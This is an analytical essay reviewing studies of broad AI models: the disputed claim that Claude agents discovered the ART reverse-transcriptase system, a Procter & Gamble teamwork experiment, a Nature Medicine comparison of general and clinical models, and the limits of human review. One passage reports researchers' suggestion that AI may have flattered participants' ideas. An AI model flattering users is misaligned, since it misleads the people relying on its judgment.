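Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) presents the first result from the company's new biology laboratory and credits Claude with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The search was for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Biologists use these enzymes as laboratory tools, so a new kind could be valuable.

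In the accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they wanted a language model for this. A conventional program sorts DNA sequences by features that someone chose in advance, so it misses oddities that nobody thought to list. An expert might notice them but can't look through a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins.

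*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They narrowed more than 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then wrote detailed reports on the best 20. The agents processed about 210 million tokens, only about a thousand per enzyme, so they probably used ordinary software for most of the early sorting.

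One agent noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals in the raw DNA beside an enzyme gene. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and the array of repeats. It occurs mainly in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

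Other researchers had already described part of this. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* reported such an enzyme in one of these viruses and the noncoding DNA next to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies of the enzyme and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the array and the extra protein.

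Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks that Anthropic's scientists then carried out. They reanalysed data from another group's 2022 experiment and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection. In the laboratory, they also put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. One of the 200,000 enzymes has reached an early stage of testing, and there is still no evidence that it can edit genes.

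In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, calls the results very interesting but preliminary. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees it as a real change that the agents received only a broad direction and had to judge for themselves what was interesting. He adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

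### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. The group had used the same 2022 infection data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

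The group had named the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published them. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR, because he considers these systems retrons, a known type in which the enzyme makes DNA from an RNA template.

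Mestre acknowledges that he has no proof that Anthropic used his work. He says information about his research may have entered Claude's training data, but he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew more about these systems, and steered the search more, than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations.

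The team's background gives some support to the idea that people guided the agents. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out to CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that lead author Peter Yoon came from the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Finkelstein counts four senior molecular biologists among the preprint's six authors. People also chose reverse transcriptases, which was already a good hint. None of this shows that people told the agents which system to find.

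Both sides could also have found the same thing independently. The DNA sequences and the 2022 data were public, so anyone who looked closely at the right stretch could have seen the repeats. Yoon and colleagues report that in the session transcripts, Claude Mythos 5 recognized the pattern directly from the DNA, and that they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That fits a general ability to spot repeats better than it fits a memory of Mestre's thesis. A leak is still possible, because something the model learned in training could have made an agent more likely to examine that stretch or find it interesting.

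Whichever explanation is right, breadth seems to have played a modest part. The agents compared a pattern in virus DNA with a famous system in bacteria, both of which any specialist in this area knows. Finkelstein credits AI with finding needles in haystacks and quickly following many fruitless paths, but he does not list broad knowledge of distant fields among its strengths.

### A new link or an old one

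A link of Swanson's kind always connects facts people already knew, so finding those facts in a model's input doesn't show that the link is old. That depends on whether the input also contained the connection between them. The connection could be in the training data, the prompt, a document the system looked up, or the way a scientist framed the problem.

Outsiders can largely settle this for the co-scientist, because they can read the 2023 paper and see how much it covers. They can't do so for ART, because the relevant documents are Mestre's private files and Anthropic's training data. Only Anthropic can compare the two, and it has an interest in the result. elDiarioAR reports that mathematicians have voiced similar suspicions about OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

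A literature search doesn't solve the problem either. Claude searched for earlier descriptions of the repeats, and Anthropic says it knows of none, but Mestre's group had the finding in its files. Even a search that shows a result is unpublished can't show that nobody has found it. If models can go through public data in a day while research groups take years to publish, overlaps like this one will probably become common even if no private data leaks.

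Researchers could rerun Anthropic's search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group identified the RNAs. If the older model found ART from the same instructions, a leak of the group's work would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be hard to interpret, because older models are also weaker. Publishing the complete instructions and every candidate report would help answer the charge that humans steered the search.

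The fish oil link can't serve as a test for today's models, since their training data includes accounts of Swanson's work. It would be a fair test for a model trained only on text from before 1986. For current models, researchers could fix the model and the prompts on a known date, publish the full list of proposed links, and count how many later experiments confirm. They could also ask specialists for a list at the same time, which would expand Peltz's comparison of five drugs into one large enough to support conclusions. Because the published list would include the failures, it would also show how much checking it took to find each real link.

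Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to open-source models without waiting for such tests, and Finkelstein expects that many researchers will hesitate to enter unpublished results into these tools.

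## Against specialists and teams: a company experiment and a medical comparison

Wood's hypothetical team of mathematicians might have found the unit distance construction without a model. Companies have real teams, so they are a better place to test whether a broad model can replace one.

Breadth could give an advantage in three ways. One person with a model might do the work of a team and save the time its members would spend coordinating. A model might help people who have no specialist to ask, such as a planner with a legal question. Or it might outperform the best specialist in a field. A model can have one of these advantages without the others. In the hospital example, the model could help a physician with law but did worse than the lawyer.

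An experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) mainly provides evidence on whether AI can replace a team. A medical study compares general models with specialized software made for clinicians.

### Four ways of working at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 791 P&G employees, 776 of whom provided complete data. Between May and July 2024, each employee spent a day online developing an idea for their part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The idea could be a new product, a package or a way of selling in shops.

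The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool. Each pair had one employee from research and development and one from the commercial side, because P&G normally starts new products with small teams of this kind. The tool ran on GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions, and its users got an hour of training.

Each person or pair listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts with backgrounds in business and technology scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or under which condition. On average, a proposal received more than three scores.

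The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI. The last two columns are calculated from the published effects.

| Who worked | Proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth | Top-tenth proposals per 100 employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| A pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% | 7.7 |
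| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% | 7.5 |

One person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. The person with AI scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, but a rough calculation from the published errors gives a margin of about 0.22 either way, so the difference could be chance. The effects are also modest, since an increase of 0.37 standard deviations corresponds to a score about 9.6% higher.

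The AI proposals were more than twice as long as those written without AI, and the judges might have mistaken length for quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that longer proposals did not score higher among people without AI, but most of those proposals were short. Better evidence against this explanation is that the five initial ideas were better with AI before anyone had developed them.

The pairs with AI wrote the largest share of top-tenth proposals, but the numbers are small, about 19 compared with 12 from individuals with AI. A pair also uses two people's working day, so per 100 employees the two arrangements produced about the same number of excellent proposals. A company that wants the best possible answer to one problem might still prefer pairs. One with many problems could let everyone work alone with AI, though its managers would have twice as many proposals to read.

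The experiment probably left out much of the difficulty of coordination. P&G executives told the researchers that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet, but the organizers had arranged the meetings in advance. But most of the partners barely knew each other and worked together for one day by video, so an established team might have done better. The teams also had only two people, so the result doesn't show that one person with a model could replace the physician, lawyer and engineer who plan a hospital wing.

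AI raised individuals' scores by 0.37 but pairs' scores by only 0.15. Since people in pairs already have a colleague, Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI doing what a colleague would otherwise do. They present this as a rough indication, and it is very rough, because the pairs' gain could be due to chance, in which case the true share could be almost any figure.

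P&G made gifts to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and four of the authors work for the company. The researchers registered their main questions before collecting data, which limited their freedom to choose among results afterwards.

### Technical and commercial staff

The judges also rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Pairs without AI tended to produce either a clearly technical or a clearly commercial proposal, perhaps because one partner dominated, while pairs with AI more often produced one in between.

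This is the experiment's most direct evidence about breadth. GPT-4 apparently had enough knowledge of marketing to help a researcher write a less one-sided proposal, and enough of product technology to help a marketer do the same. But a balanced proposal isn't necessarily an expert one. Missing technical knowledge should make a proposal less feasible, yet the judges found no significant difference in feasibility between the four groups.

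The model may also have narrowed the difference just by writing the text. In many proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI tool. AI-assisted proposals were also more similar to each other in meaning than those written without AI. Staff from both departments might therefore have submitted balanced proposals written largely by GPT-4 without learning much about the other department's work.

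Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that employees who rarely develop new products gained about as much working alone with AI as pairs without AI did when the pair included someone who does this work regularly. The researchers conclude that AI can substitute for missing expertise.

The figures support this less well than it seems. Without AI, inexperienced employees working alone scored −0.01 on average, and experienced ones scored 0.01. If experience made no difference to the score, the inexperienced employees had no disadvantage for AI to correct. Perhaps any P&G employee could do the task about equally well.

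### Related experiments on teams

These effect sizes come from models that are now more than two years old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues treat them only as a guide to the direction of the effects. The related experiments described here had partly similar results, but none repeats the P&G design with a current model.

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) compares teams with and without AI. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), AI improved the teams' solutions by two to four percentage points. After an adjustment for time spent, individuals with AI did as well as teams without AI but worse than teams with it. The review also describes an experiment by Ju and Aral, in which people paired with AI made 60% to 73% more advertisements than people paired with each other. In field tests, the two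 sets of advertisements had similar click rates.

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) tests teams of AI agents with no human members, running on later models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents were less creative than smaller ones. Creativity scores also fell among human groups, from 0.155 with three members to 0.142 with six, but that drop could be chance. If the pattern holds for models in general, replacing a team with many copies of one model would remove only some of the coordination problems.

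### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that help clinicians find and apply medical evidence.

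The general models did better on two public tests, MedQA, which tests medical knowledge, and HealthBench, which uses conversations about health. Neither result is strong evidence, because the models may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI also created HealthBench, and the three general models graded the HealthBench answers by majority vote.

After peer reviewers objected to the lack of human judges, the researchers added a better test. They took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a GPT model during routine care, and included Google's AI Overviews among the systems compared. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer.

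| System | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The three general models averaged 3.56 and the two clinical tools about 3.21. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so the lead doesn't come from a few unusual judges. But harmful advice and invented facts may matter more to a patient than the difference in average score, and the systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced either.

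Part of OpenEvidence's deficit was in presentation, as it scored only 2.84 for clarity. If the overall rating is the simple average of the four qualities, it averaged 3.37 on the other three. Scoring 3.37 for clarity too would have closed nearly half of its gap with Claude. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT tells Spichak that physicians' overall judgments favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational. She still considers this test one of the most convincing parts of the study.

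The questions may also have favoured the general models, because clinicians had already chosen to put them to a GPT model. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If his colleagues in New York work the same way, the test contained too few of the simple lookups that suit a clinical tool.

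### The dispute over the result

OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper, claiming that the authors had wanted to use its software in a competing product and that the study appeared after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the authors stand by their study and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that outsiders couldn't reproduce the study, and that it lacked a rigorous standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published sample questions and the rating guide, but not all 100 questions.

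A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models. OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection for that study and paid the physicians who judged the answers. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers also pointed to NOHARM, a test of clinical safety on which a medical model narrowly beat the best general one. The blind ratings from NYU are good evidence that general models can match these tools on physicians' questions, but the ranking could differ on another set of questions.

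### Newer, larger or broader

The general models might have won only because they were newer. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overall result with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lead did not depend on the latest releases. But those models were also new when the researchers tested them. A reviewer noted that companies update general models more often, and suggested that medical tools might overtake them if progress in general models slows.

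Size is another possible explanation. Ghassemi told Spichak that general models often outperform smaller specialized ones once they are large enough to take in text, images and data from specialist fields. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of breadth, and neither did the earlier comparison with science-specialized models in SEE.

Google's AI Overview is also a general-purpose product, yet it scored about the same as the clinical tools, so breadth alone can't explain the ranking. The researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through programming interfaces, because the clinical tools offered none. Hidden instructions or length limits could have made the websites' answers worse.

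The results give no evidence that knowing law or chemistry helped the general models with medicine. To test that, researchers would need two models of the same size and age, one trained mainly on medicine and the other on everything. The cause matters less to a hospital choosing a product. If the ratings are right, it can buy a general model and get knowledge of other fields without giving up quality in medicine.

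### Which advantage the studies support

The P&G experiment supports the first advantage, replacing a team, within narrow limits. One employee with GPT-4 matched a pair on a one-day task in which both partners already knew the company and its products. This saved a day of one person's work. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the employee contributed.

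The evidence on whether AI helps people with no specialist at hand is indirect. P&G's research staff, working without a commercial colleague, wrote proposals that were more commercial when they used AI. The medical study suggests that a clinic without a specialized tool could get answers of similar quality from a general model. But physicians both asked the questions and judged the answers in that study. A nurse or patient with no doctor nearby might ask a worse question and fail to notice a dangerous answer.

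Neither study supports a claim that AI beats the best specialist. The P&G study randomly assigned employees to pairs rather than selecting the company's best product developers, and the medical study compared software only with other software. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists trials and evaluations in which models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected reasoning tasks. Most of these used simulated or written cases, and according to the comment, they don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Outperforming a sample of clinicians is also easier than outperforming the leading expert on a particular disease.

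### If everyone can use the same model

All the human gains in the P&G experiment went to people who used AI, which suggests an objection to treating breadth as an advantage of AI over people. If anyone can consult the same model, its breadth helps whoever has access. In Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with dodos and human settlers, the dodos would have the settlers' tools. Two law firms that use the same model both gain an adviser on engineering, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

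The objection fits the P&G experiment well because about three quarters of the participants already had access to ChatGPT at work. The groups without AI therefore worked in a way that was already becoming less common in 2024. A company deciding how to organize its staff today would learn more from comparing individuals with AI to teams with AI.

However, people with access to the same AI don't all benefit equally. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some customer-service workers an AI assistant. On average, service became faster and customers rated it more highly. The weakest workers improved the most, while the best ones replied more slowly and more of their customers had to make contact again. Access to the same AI can therefore narrow the differences between people, partly because the best performers do worse with it.

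How people use a model also matters. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues studied 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap, who all had the same AI tool. Some pairs had to discuss the task aloud and then ask the tool to write a document from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale than those of people who used AI as they liked. Differences in session timing, dropout rates and how the grading treated length make it uncertain how much of the lower score was due to the method.

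These results qualify the objection but don't refute it. They show that some people get more from a model than others do, which is still an advantage of some people over others.

### When checking becomes the slow step

A stronger reply is that people can benefit from a shared model only as fast as they can check its work. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, one expert can check about four of GPT-5's drafts in an eight-hour day, while the model can write about a hundred. The expert would still check only about four if the model were twice as fast. An organization that stopped reviewing could use all hundred drafts, but AI working without people would then have most of the advantage.

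Whether skipping the review saves time depends on how much extra work mistakes cause. Suppose a share q of drafts are unfit for use, each unfit draft causes L minutes of extra work if nobody catches it, and a review takes c minutes and catches every one. Skipping the review then saves time on average if qL < c. With c = 109 and GPT-5's estimated failure rate of 18%, L must be below about 10 hours. If only 2% of drafts were unfit, the limit would rise to about 91 hours. The reply therefore becomes stronger as models become more reliable, even if reviews take no longer than before.

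*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) provides some direct evidence that review falls behind. It describes a pilot in which three teams, totaling 12 researchers, had 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper with AI. Observers recorded 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result as it was and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. All three teams said they had trouble absorbing the material, and one decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Meanwhile, an automated system wrote a complete draft on the same problem without human help.

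This pilot is a weak basis for a general claim. Nobody scored the quality of the teams' papers or the automated draft, and a 100-minute deadline would make almost any review too slow. The decisions may also be missing because the observers couldn't keep up. Sankaran and Banerjee accept that the study doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of time pressure.

The P&G experiment had no deadline that extreme, but people using AI were also worse at choosing among their own ideas. They picked the best of their five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Random picks would be right 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have flattered people's ideas, or that people understood ideas less well when AI had helped produce them. Still, the ideas they chose were better on average, because AI had improved the whole set.

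Human involvement can lower quality as well as speed. Sankaran and Banerjee cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. If the AI is better, a company could improve the result by removing the person. But the average covers different tasks, and some combinations do better than others. In the experiment described in *AI and jobs*, teams with AI beat individuals with AI, which suggests that more human discussion can still help.

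Some checking can be quick. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, and an advertiser can publish many advertisements and see from the clicks which ones work. AI working alone is therefore likely to gain an advantage first in work where checking is automatic or mistakes do little harm. Medicine is a harder case. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, told Spichak that it would be "crazy" to follow all its recommendations for every patient.
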